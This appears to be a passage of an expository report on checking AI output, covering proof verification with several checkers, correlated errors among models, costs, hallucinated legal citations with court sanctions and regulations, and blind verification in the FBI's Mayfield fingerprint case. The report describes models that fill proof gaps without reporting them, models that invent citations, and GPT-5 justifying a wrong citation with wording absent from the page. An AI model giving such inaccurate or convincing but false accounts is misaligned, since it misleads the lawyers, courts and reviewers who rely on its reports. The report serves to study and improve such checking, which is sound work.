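The difference between the strong models and Qwen3-30B is too large to dismiss, even though the researchers were judging their own method and had at most 20 cases per model. Rejecting on any flag suits a checker whose objections usually have some basis. With a weak checker, extra calls mostly produce more unfounded objections.

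A second check of a flagged step can judge the step from scratch or assess the first checker's objection. Judging from scratch keeps the two verdicts more independent. In a pilot that Song describes, a verifier and a director with access to the earlier stages' conclusions only agreed with them. The calibrator in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* also sees the earlier objections, yet it improved the results, perhaps because it has to compare those objections with the original proof.

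### Giving one model several prompts

Checks by the same model can differ more if each looks for a different kind of fault. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) used this to improve smaller models. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models on olympiad-level proofs that human experts had graded. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of faulty proofs rejected. It ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

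The gap came mainly from false acceptances. The smaller models' false-acceptance rate was 13.3 percentage points higher on average, while the false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points. The smaller models were also less consistent. Their share of proofs that received the same verdict in all three runs was up to 25 points lower.

When GPT-OSS-120B accepted a flawed proof, it had often either repeated the flawed reasoning or filled in the missing argument itself without reporting the gap. Naik and colleagues had the programming agent Claude Code search for prompts that would prevent this. One prompt it found tells the model to repair the proof and to reject it if any repairs are needed, so a model that tends to fill gaps now reports them. At least one of 12 prompts led the model to the right error in 137 of 140 faulty proofs, compared with 108 for the strictest prompt alone.

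The search had used those same 140 proofs, so the result is a best case. Some of the prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of sound proofs, and a rule that rejects a proof if any prompt flags it would reject even more. A second search therefore looked for prompts and a voting rule that worked well together. The final version makes 12 calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialized ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight approve. On ProofBench, one of the three sets of proofs, this version raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%.

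The number of calls doesn't explain the improvement. Running the best single prompt 12 times did worse, even though the researchers picked the voting threshold after seeing the results. Putting all the instructions into one long prompt did no better than an ordinary prompt. Naik and colleagues conclude that the specialized prompts make less correlated mistakes. But the search also tuned these prompts to work together, so some of the gain may come from that.

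A smaller model using 12 calls can therefore check proofs about as well as some frontier models do in a single call. Naik and colleagues applied the 12-call method only to the open models, so the experiment doesn't show whether frontier models would move ahead again if they used it too.

In the same study, a strict prompt that made GPT-5.2 go through proofs step by step lowered its balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because it rejected correct proofs. The researchers suspect that the model focused on local problems and overlooked parts of the proof that resolved them.

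### A checker from another model family

A different model may catch errors that the model that wrote the answer can't find under any prompt. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models on nine sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics and Sudoku to factual knowledge. Each checker saw a question and a complete answer and judged whether the answer was correct.

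They imagine a solver that keeps writing new answers until the checker accepts one. With enough attempts, the final answer is right as often as accepted answers are in general. The benefit of the checker, which they call verifier gain, is therefore

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (share of all answers that are right).

Suppose a solver is right half the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Of 100 answers, it accepts 45 right and 15 wrong, so 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points over the solver alone. If the checker accepts 60% of wrong answers instead, the gain falls to 10 points. A checker that accepts everything gives no gain. When the researchers let solvers make up to ten attempts, the formula predicted the actual improvement well.

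On average, models gained least from checking their own answers, more when a model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from another family did. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Comparing models before and after training for reasoning showed the same pattern. The training made them accept more of their own wrong answers, but also made them more useful for checking other families' answers.

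Reasoning models may gain little from a separate self-check because they already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Lu and colleagues also found that a checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the solver's. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

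These averages don't fully separate the effect of model family from the effect of capability. If 95% of a strong model's answers are right, checking itself can raise its accuracy by at most five points. When it checks models from other families, many of them are weaker, so there is more room for improvement and the errors are probably easier to spot. This limit doesn't apply to the link between similarity and false acceptances, but capability could still explain part of that link, because two strong models may write similar solutions and strong models' errors are harder for any checker to catch.

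Jain's experiment on choosing among eight answers suggests that the verifier's capability matters. Compared with the model's own selection, a stronger verifier from another family raised the share of AIME problems where the right answer was chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. With only 86 problems, these are changes of three problems gained and two lost, so the direction is plausible but the sizes are unreliable. Majority voting didn't solve the selection problem either. A different model is worth trying if it is at least as capable as the one that wrote the answer, but a weaker one may make the result worse.

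### One reviewer of each kind

Song also had GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash review the 30 texts that Claude had written for *Cross-Context Review*. As single reviewers, none was significantly better than Claude in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, at about 32% compared with Claude's 28.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24% to 27%.

Combining reviewers made a bigger difference. The table counts the planted errors that at least one review found in the first run.

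| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The mixed pair of one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 14 percentage points more of the planted errors than the two Claude reviews did (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). A single GPT-5.4 review found as many planted errors as two Claude reviews, so the gain could come from adding a stronger reviewer as well as from the two models finding different errors.

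A pair of GPT-5.4 reviews is therefore the more informative comparison. On the 29 texts with complete data, it found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair. The gap of 4.1 percentage points has a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so it could easily be due to chance. To tell whether a reviewer finds more errors because it is a different model from the writer or because it is more capable, GPT-5.4 would also have to write texts for both models to review. Using a different model would matter if each model found more errors in the other's texts than in its own, but if GPT-5.4 found more in both sets, the explanation would be that it is the better reviewer.

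The study could also understate the value of a different model, because a different model should help most with errors that Claude tends to overlook, and the planted errors may not be of that kind.

The 56.7% figure is also less certain because it comes from the best combination of runs. Mixed pairs ranged from 44.7% to 56.7%, and pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. Claude's reviews may also have lost credit because they were in English and the answer key was in Korean. When Song repeated the comparison on existing data from an older benchmark, the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more than two reviews by the same model, a difference that could be due to chance.

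The two reviewers' findings also overlapped more than independent ones would. If they had been independent, the pair should have found about 64% of the errors, since

0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427 ≈ 0.64.

Some errors are probably easy for both models and others hard for both. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total by only two errors, to 58.0%.

Claude had a higher F1 than every outside model on program code, but a lower one than all of them on technical tutorials. Song didn't test these differences for significance, but they suggest trying both kinds of reviewer on a sample before choosing one.

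A second model adds false alarms as well as findings. Song's program classified 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms as caused by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly said that a feature or tool mentioned in the text didn't exist. A legal reviewer with outdated knowledge could object to a recent statute in the same way, so it helps to give the reviewer the source.

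### Mistakes that models share

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%.

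Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. A stronger outside reviewer may therefore share more of the author's mistakes.

Models can share wrong answers without sharing flaws, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will also agree on an answer that counts as an error. But a judge that compares an answer with its own will approve any mistake it would have made too. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The judges also underestimated stronger models, because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

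Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is close to what an isolated step check asks about a step and its premises. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

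The nine votes are worth nine independent votes if φ = 0 and one if φ = 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. In the 20-step example, a correlation of 0.391 would mean that the second check copies the first check's verdict 39% of the time. Requiring the second check to confirm each flag would then pass about 65% of sound plans, compared with 95% if the checks were independent.

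The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have been right on about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to better judges, and similar methods of combining votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected with independent errors.

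The correct answer in these tests was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible readings, and their errors could be less correlated on questions with a definite answer, such as the date 60 days before 30 June. But a separate test where judges chose the better of two responses also gave about two effective votes.

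### What the extra calls cost

Short calls are individually cheap, but there are many of them, and each repeats the instructions. Suppose a plan has 20 steps of 100 tokens, the instructions take 300 tokens, and each step has two premises. The methods then need this much input:

| Method | Calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in one call | 1 | 2,300 |
| Each step with known premises | 20 | 12,000 |
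| Same, plus a call per step to find the premises | 40 | 39,000 |
| Each step with the whole plan in view | 20 | 46,000 |

Finding the premises uses more input than checking the steps, because each call to find premises reads the plan up to that point. If the author lists the premises while writing, as in Ling and colleagues' format, these calls are unnecessary. The difference grows with the plan's length. For 100 steps, checking each step with known premises takes 60,000 tokens of input, while checking each with the whole plan in view takes more than a million.

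Output often adds more to the cost than input. Huang and colleagues count one output token as eight input tokens for GPT-5-mini, based on its prices. If the checker writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each of 20 steps, the resulting 10,000 output tokens cost as much as 80,000 input tokens. A single call that examined every step as closely would write about as much, so most of the extra cost of step checks comes from the additional reasoning. A fair comparison should therefore give both methods the same budget. Song's comparison of two reviews with two reviews matches the number of calls but not the amount of computation.

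When Gemini 3 Pro solved the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Huang and colleagues measured the cost of writing, checking and revising together:

| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens, weighted by price |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| Up to 12 checks of the whole proof per round | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Whole proof first, then smaller and smaller parts | 22 | 985,000 |

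Checking in smaller and smaller parts scored higher than repeated whole-proof checks and cost a quarter less. It saves money because an obvious error ends the process before the detailed checks. It still cost more than seven times as much as a single attempt. The ranking is uncertain because the scores come from one set of six solutions per method, and on one problem both kinds of checking lowered the score from 6 to 4.

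Reusing work also saves computation. For its hardest proofs, *Pseudo-Formalization* wrote the modular version once and ran all the repeated checks on it, instead of rewriting the proof for each run. The drawback is that a mistake in the rewrite affects every check.

A program can also run a resource-intensive check only when lighter checks disagree. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a system that calls a logic solver only when five models split 3–2, since one changed vote would reverse the result. This uses limited computation well when the models' errors differ, but it can't catch errors they all share. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges unanimously gave the same wrong answer on 29 of 1,000 items, and a system that checked only split votes would have accepted all 29.

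## Checking AI-assisted legal work

Several models can agree on a wrong answer, so checking an answer against an outside record can be more useful than asking another model. Legal work allows many such checks. In a brief, the written argument filed with a court, lawyers support most of their claims about the law by citing earlier decisions, which a reader with access can look up.

Many people file AI-written documents without doing this. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database, tracks court decisions about false material that AI produced, mostly invented citations. On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). Two months earlier the count was 1,922, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. Some of the additions may be older decisions.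 More than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit Free Law Project. Most of the others involve people who represent themselves. With a few exceptions, the database includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on false material, so it leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed.

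Newer models still produce false citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive versions of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% were false for the GPT-3.5 versions, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so current models may do better. The newer versions also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which leaves more to check.

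### A lawyer who relied on the tool's own check

In *Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor, Inc.*, a homeowner in the Los Angeles area sued State Farm, her contractor and others over repairs after a fire. Her lawyers discovered that State Farm's motions cited cases that did not exist. In court papers quoted by CalMatters, one of State Farm's lawyers said she had used an AI tool called Irys. She had wrongly believed that it was part of her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a commercial research service, and that it "performed an internal cite check".

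She confirmed that eight filings contained seven citations to nonexistent cases, along with wrong case titles and quotations that didn't appear in the opinions she cited. The lead trial lawyer told the court that he hadn't known she was using AI. The firm apologized and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that a judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99, one cent less than the amount that must be reported to the State Bar of California.

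A finished brief looks the same whether a program has looked up every citation or none. If the tool had been expected to log the database record that each citation matched, the lawyer could have seen from an empty log that the check had never run.

### Five checks on one citation

A citation can fail in several ways, and each needs a different source to detect. The table extends a similar one by Hicks.

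| Question | What the checker must see | Can a database settle it without a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited case exist? | The citation and an index of decisions | Yes, if the index is complete |
| Is the quotation exact? | The quotation and the opinion's text, with page numbers | Mostly, with a text search |
| Does the case support the claim? | The claim, the cited passage and its surroundings | No |
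| Is the case still good law? | Later decisions and statutes | Partly |
| Does the argument hold together? | The whole brief and the client's file | No |

*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) shows how the checks work on a real sentence from a court opinion. The opinion explains the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a company's optimistic forecast may not be misleading if specific warnings come with it. According to the opinion, the doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context". The sentence cites page 169 of *Rubinstein v. Collins* and notes that *Rubinstein* was citing the *Trump Casino* securities case at 7 F.3d 357, 371. That refers to volume 7 of the Federal Reporter's third series, with the decision starting on page 357 and the relevant passage on page 371. The original opinion gave page 364 for the passage, and Verma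 changed it to 371 to create an error.

1. A lookup finds both cases at the volumes and starting pages given, so both exist.
2. A program searches *Rubinstein* for the quoted words. By convention, "citing" marks a case that *Rubinstein* relied on, while "quoting" would mean that the words came from there. A program that searched *Trump Casino* instead might reject a sound quotation.
3. A model or a person compares the claim with page 371 of *Trump Casino*. That page is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City, so it doesn't support the claim.
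4. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision, shows whether any court has overruled either case. Someone also has to check for new legislation. Congress gave many company forecasts separate protection in 1995, after both decisions, so the older doctrine may not be the rule that matters.
5. A lawyer reads the whole brief and asks whether the doctrine helps this client. It does little for a company accused of misstating something that had already happened.

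Only the third check fails outright. A tool that looked up cases and stopped there would have approved the citation.

### What a lookup can settle

The Free Law Project's CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, can match a brief's citations against more than 18 million others. A program should compare the case name as well as the number. ChatGPT gave Liu and colleagues a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, which is a real location, but the case there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

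A failed lookup is weaker evidence than a successful one, because free databases have gaps. The briefs in Liu and colleagues' test set contained 132 different citations that were correct but returned nothing on CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9% of them as false, while GPT-5, with the same search tools, marked 25.0% as false and confirmed many of the others through web searches or other routes. A checker should therefore have separate verdicts for "not found" and "false", so that a person can try a commercial database before accusing anyone of inventing a case.

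Page numbers are harder to check because they often come from commercial publishers. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. People without a paid subscription have the same problem. By contrast, Canada has a free national database that covers nearly every decision since 2001, and one tribunal there said a simple search is enough to check whether a case exists.

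An ordinary program is well suited to checking exact quotations. Verma describes a real filing that cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributed to it two sentences about a lawyer's duty to supervise that aren't in the opinion. A reader who knows the case might find them plausible because the idea fits the *Zubulake* decisions in general, but a text search would show at once that they are missing. The search has to allow for the brackets and omitted words common in lawyers' quotations, and for the scanning errors common in old opinions.

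### Whether the cited page supports the claim

Verma tested the third check on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Each call contained the paragraph with the citation marked and the text of the cited page, or the full decision if the citation gave no page. This is an isolated step check with the cited page as the premise. Verma replaced the case with an unrelated one in some citations and changed only the page number in others. The table shows results on court opinions, in percent. For the last two columns, Verma added instructions to look for quoted words on the page and to reject pages that only covered the same topic.

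| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong page caught, stricter prompt | Sound citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 60.6 | 34.9 | 77.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 68.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8 | 59.8 | 13.1 | 73.2 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 59.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 56.3 | 11.0 | 67.7 | 13.7 |
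| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 51.5 | 5.1 |

The models caught nearly every unrelated case but missed many citations to the wrong page of the right case, because another page of the same decision usually has the same parties and area of law. Narrowing the context doesn't prevent this mistake. GPT-5 saw only the page about Atlantic City casinos and still approved the *Trump Casino* citation, saying the page contained an explicit instruction for courts to consider statements in context. In roughly two thirds of its misses, GPT-5's explanation cited wording that wasn't on the page.

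A text search would have flagged many of these misses. When a claim included a quotation and GPT-5 failed to notice that the cited page was wrong, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. But a search would also flag some sound citations, like the *Rubinstein* one, where the quoted words come from a different case. Another option, which Verma did not test, is to have a model describe what the page establishes before it sees the claim, much as Dhuliawala and colleagues hid the draft from their fact-checking model.

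Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more skeptical without making them more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms rose more than its detections, but not Claude Opus 4.6. On briefs, Claude with the stricter prompt caught 77.3% of wrong pages and flagged 7.1% of sound citations. GPT-5 with the ordinary prompt caught 77.0% of wrong pages but flagged 14.4% of sound citations.

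Suppose a brief has 40 citations, two of them to the wrong page. At those rates, either model would catch one or two of the errors. GPT-5 would also flag five or six correct citations, and Claude two or three. Checking only the flagged citations would be much quicker than checking all 40, but the lawyer would still miss an error in many briefs.

The answer key isn't perfect either. Three legal analysts labeled small samples of the citations without seeing the key and agreed with it 84% to 88% of the time. Because a discussion can run over several pages, some of the altered citations may still support the claim. A model that accepted one of these citations would lose credit for a reasonable verdict. Verma also covered only federal courts and citations that offer direct support, leaving out background references and statutes.

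### How accurate the complete tools are

A working tool has to find the citations in a document and fetch the sources before it can judge anything. The most commonly cited error rates for commercial research services that answer legal questions from retrieved documents come from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the article as finding false or unsupported material at rates of 17% to 33%. Those rates describe older versions of the products, and they measure errors in answers rather than how well a tool checks someone else's brief.

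Liu and colleagues' newer benchmark does measure how well models check legal text, though it tests general models instead of commercial legal products. It has 1,300 short texts, mostly excerpts from appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. The researchers altered half of those excerpts, for example by inventing a citation, swapping a case name, or replacing a word in a quotation with a synonym. A model had to identify the faulty passages, either from memory or with up to 30 steps of searching and reading.

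| Model | Precision and recall with search | Precision and recall from memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.8% and 84.4% | 36.9% and 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% and 66.9% | 25.3% and 43.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% and 65.0% | 45.9% and 31.5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% and 62.8% | – |

Access to records raised recall for all five models tested with and without it, but lowered precision for three of them, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often treated a missing record as proof of a fake. With search, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. About six in ten of its flags were wrong. Real filings usually contain fewer errors than these excerpts, so a larger share of flags would probably be wrong in practice. Claude Code, which ran in its own software with a similar budget, raised far fewer false alarms but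 missed more than a third of the errors.

GPT-5 handled every citation in an excerpt in a single search run and kept one running record of its conclusions. It reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, and this caused 36.7% of its misses among the error types that Liu and colleagues examined closely. A separate run for each citation would give the last citation as many steps as the first. That is a practical reason to split legal checks, especially as one brief in their collection has more than 1,000 citations. However, they did not compare the two arrangements.

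The agents also found more than ten genuine mistakes in the original briefs, which human lawyers had written and filed. A reviewer can use such a tool on any brief, whether or not AI helped write it.

Georgia Tech students built the newest of these tools, the Mellea Legal Requirements Checker. It extracts the case citations from a document, then checks that each one is real and supports the text. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes a test on 26 public court filings with false citations and gives a processing time of about eight minutes per document. The announcement doesn't include the share of errors caught or the false-alarm rate, so readers can't yet use it to compare the tool with others. The software calls a model repeatedly until the output satisfies rules written in ordinary code. These rules can require a verdict and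 a page number for every citation, but they can't ensure that the verdict is right.

### Experiments on legal reasoning

Citations are only part of legal reasoning, and *LegalReasoner* (2025) extends step-by-step checking to the argument itself. It splits the reasoning toward a court judgment into steps and scores each one in three ways. Correctness measures whether the step fits the facts and legal logic, and progressiveness measures whether it moves toward a judgment. Potential measures how often the reasoning so far leads to the right result. The program writes N different continuations from that step and calculates

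potential = (continuations that reach the court's actual decision) / N.

If six of eight continuations from a step reach the court's decision, the step's potential is 0.75. Calculating potential requires knowing that decision, so it can label steps in decided cases for training a verifier but can't score steps in a pending case. A bad step can also have high potential, because the continuations may correct it or reach the same result for other reasons. GPT-4 assigns the correctness score by comparing the step with the case facts, the court's reasoning and the judgment, which is far more information than an isolated check would have available.

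No controlled legal experiment appears to compare isolated checks with a model grading its own brief. Verma tested isolated checks but not self-evaluation. Liu and colleagues compared search with no search, so the gains they found come from better information. The argument for isolation in law therefore rests on the experiments in mathematics and planning. Legal tests do directly support providing access to the cited sources.

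### What isolation loses in legal documents

A single page of an opinion may not show what the court decided. It may summarize an argument that the court rejects two pages later, or it may belong to a dissent. A checker with only that page could find the exact claim there and approve the citation. It could also reject a sound citation because the supporting sentence starts on the previous page. Giving the checker the neighboring pages and noting whose opinion it is would fix many of these cases with little extra work.

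The problem is more systematic in contracts, because they define a term in one clause and use it in others. Suppose the first clause of the tenant's lease defines "days" as working days. A checker that sees only the 60-day clause would approve 1 May as the deadline. But 60 working days are 12 weeks, so the deadline is 7 April if 30 June is a weekday, and earlier if public holidays fall in between.

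Cross-references have the same effect. The notice clause might begin "subject to clause 22", and clause 22 might forbid ending the lease in its first year. A program can handle both problems by searching a clause for defined terms and clause numbers, adding the relevant text to the premises, and repeating the search on the added text until it finds nothing new. In a heavily cross-referenced contract, this could bring in most of the document, and the check would no longer be very isolated.

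Facts elsewhere in the file are harder to include because the clause doesn't mention them. The landlord may have agreed by email to accept shorter notice. In a lawsuit, an earlier filing may have admitted a fact that the new brief denies. Hicks cites a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Checking every sentence of the new brief can't reveal a dropped argument. Hicks relies on a lawyer who knows the client and the case to catch these mistakes.

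A brief can also contradict itself even when every citation is sound. One section might argue that a clause has only one possible meaning, and another that the clause is ambiguous and the court should consider the parties' emails. Lawyers may make alternative arguments, but they normally say that they are doing so. A reviewer has to read both sections to tell whether the contradiction is deliberate.

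### Who has to do the checking

The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), which took effect on 15 June, makes whoever signs a filing responsible for its citations. By filing a document, the signer represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. A court can impose sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond.

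The same rule has long required good grounds for a filing, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new requirement has no such qualification. As worded, a signer who honestly trusts a faulty tool still makes a false representation, although the court may choose not to punish it. The rule doesn't define "accurately cited", so it is less clear whether citing a real case for something it doesn't support would breach this requirement or only the older one. Florida's local courts can no longer require people to disclose their use of AI, as several had.

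In California, a lawyer can't leave the checking of AI output to an assistant. The lawyer in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a July 2026 appeal ruling that Eugene Volokh excerpted at length in Reason, used AI to add quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify them. She thought he had already done so, and the brief went to the court with fictitious quotations. The court held that relying on her would have been wrong even if she had checked every quotation, because State Bar guidance requires lawyers to review AI output and lawyers have a duty to read the authorities they cite. It ordered him to pay $1,500.

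The judges also thought the quotations should have made him suspicious. They stated exactly the proposition he needed, and one supposedly came from a 26-year-old decision of the state's highest court, yet he hadn't found them when he researched the same issue earlier. An isolated check has no access to that history, but someone who had worked on the case could have taken it as a warning before looking anything up.

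The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) in England and Wales received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice from August, tells solicitors to be sure that every authority they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and that it advances their argument. These requirements cover most of the five checks. Solicitors remain accountable for AI output, and supervisors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review.

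The SRA's *Effective supervision* sets out how closely supervisors should check other people's work. The SRA updated it on 12 June 2026, after the Court of Appeal ruled that unauthorized staff may carry out litigation tasks under an authorized person's control, according to RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026). A supervisor may need some awareness of every file for high-risk work, while a small sample may be enough for routine work. The SRA warns that a supervisor who reviews items in isolation can miss patterns across a person's work. It also asks that samples include work the supervisee did not ask the supervisor to check. A firm could apply the same idea to an automated checker by having a lawyer read some of the citations it passed as well as those it flagged.

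### What helps people catch a model's errors

These rules assume that a person who reviews AI output will notice its errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps people do this. In the study, 19 undergraduates judged answers to competition mathematics problems, some with the model's reasoning and some without. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The gap is roughly four judgments out of about 152 in each condition, so the reasoning may have done no harm, but there's no sign that it helped.

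The larger experiments used language models as the readers. Zhu and colleagues divided answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then measured the readers' accuracy with the explanation in each group and averaged the four results. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5 on this measure, however often the model is right.

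More accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers came with more convincing explanations. Training on human preferences had a similar effect. For one small model on school mathematics, readers who saw the explanation caught 72% of the wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted, but only 60% after the model was trained on preferences.

Rewriting the explanations as numbered steps, in simpler language or in a more professional style gave inconsistent results. Making the model sound less certain where it had low confidence barely helped, because its confidence predicted its errors poorly. The methods that worked added information. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with alternatives and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which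 raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

Zhu and colleagues did not test legal work, and most of their readers were models, so the results for lawyers could differ. Still, their findings fit the *Trump Casino* citation, where GPT-5 confidently explained a verdict that the page contradicted. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably have accepted it, while one who had page 371 beside the claim would have seen a discussion of casinos.

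## Independent review in medicine and forensic science

A lawyer who reads a model's explanation before opening the source already knows which verdict to expect. The same problem arises in fingerprint laboratories and hospitals, where a person checking a colleague's work often knows what the colleague concluded. One remedy is to withhold that conclusion. Tests of fingerprint examiners suggest that an independent second examination would catch most errors, but the results for independent checks of hospital medication are mixed.

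### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reports that the FBI Laboratory identified the print on 19 March as that of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police reported that the print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day.

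Mayfield's print had come up in a database search as the fourth-best match of 20. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, declared the identification. John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, verified it, knowing that an FBI colleague had already made it. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, then reviewed their results without fully examining the prints himself. He later admitted that his high regard for both men had biased him. Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed expert, also agreed with the identification.

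The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* attributes the error to an unusual coincidence and poor reasoning. As many as ten features of the Madrid print had counterparts in similar positions on both men's fingers. After finding those, Green began to reason backward from Mayfield's print and "found" five more features that the Madrid print barely supported. None of the five was among the seven features he had marked before he saw Mayfield's print.

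It is less clear whether the verifiers' knowledge contributed. A panel of outside fingerprint experts thought that it had "tainted" the later examinations. The Inspector General didn't find enough evidence for this, partly because Massey declined an interview and had left no notes on his reasoning. The Inspector General also pointed out that Moses reached the same conclusion without any pressure to agree with colleagues. But Moses has said his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he evidently knew the FBI's answer. His agreement is evidence against workplace pressure as the explanation, but not against the influence of knowing the answer.

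Even so, the laboratory's verification looked weak. Wieners had been unit chief since 2001, and in thousands of identifications he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. Either the first examiners were extremely careful or the verifiers were approving nearly everything, and the record doesn't show which.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's conclusion. Some of the pairs of prints would be decoys known not to match, and the original examiner would have no part in choosing them. The office also recommended recording the analysis of a crime-scene print separately, and considering a second independent verification when a case rests on one identification from a database search.

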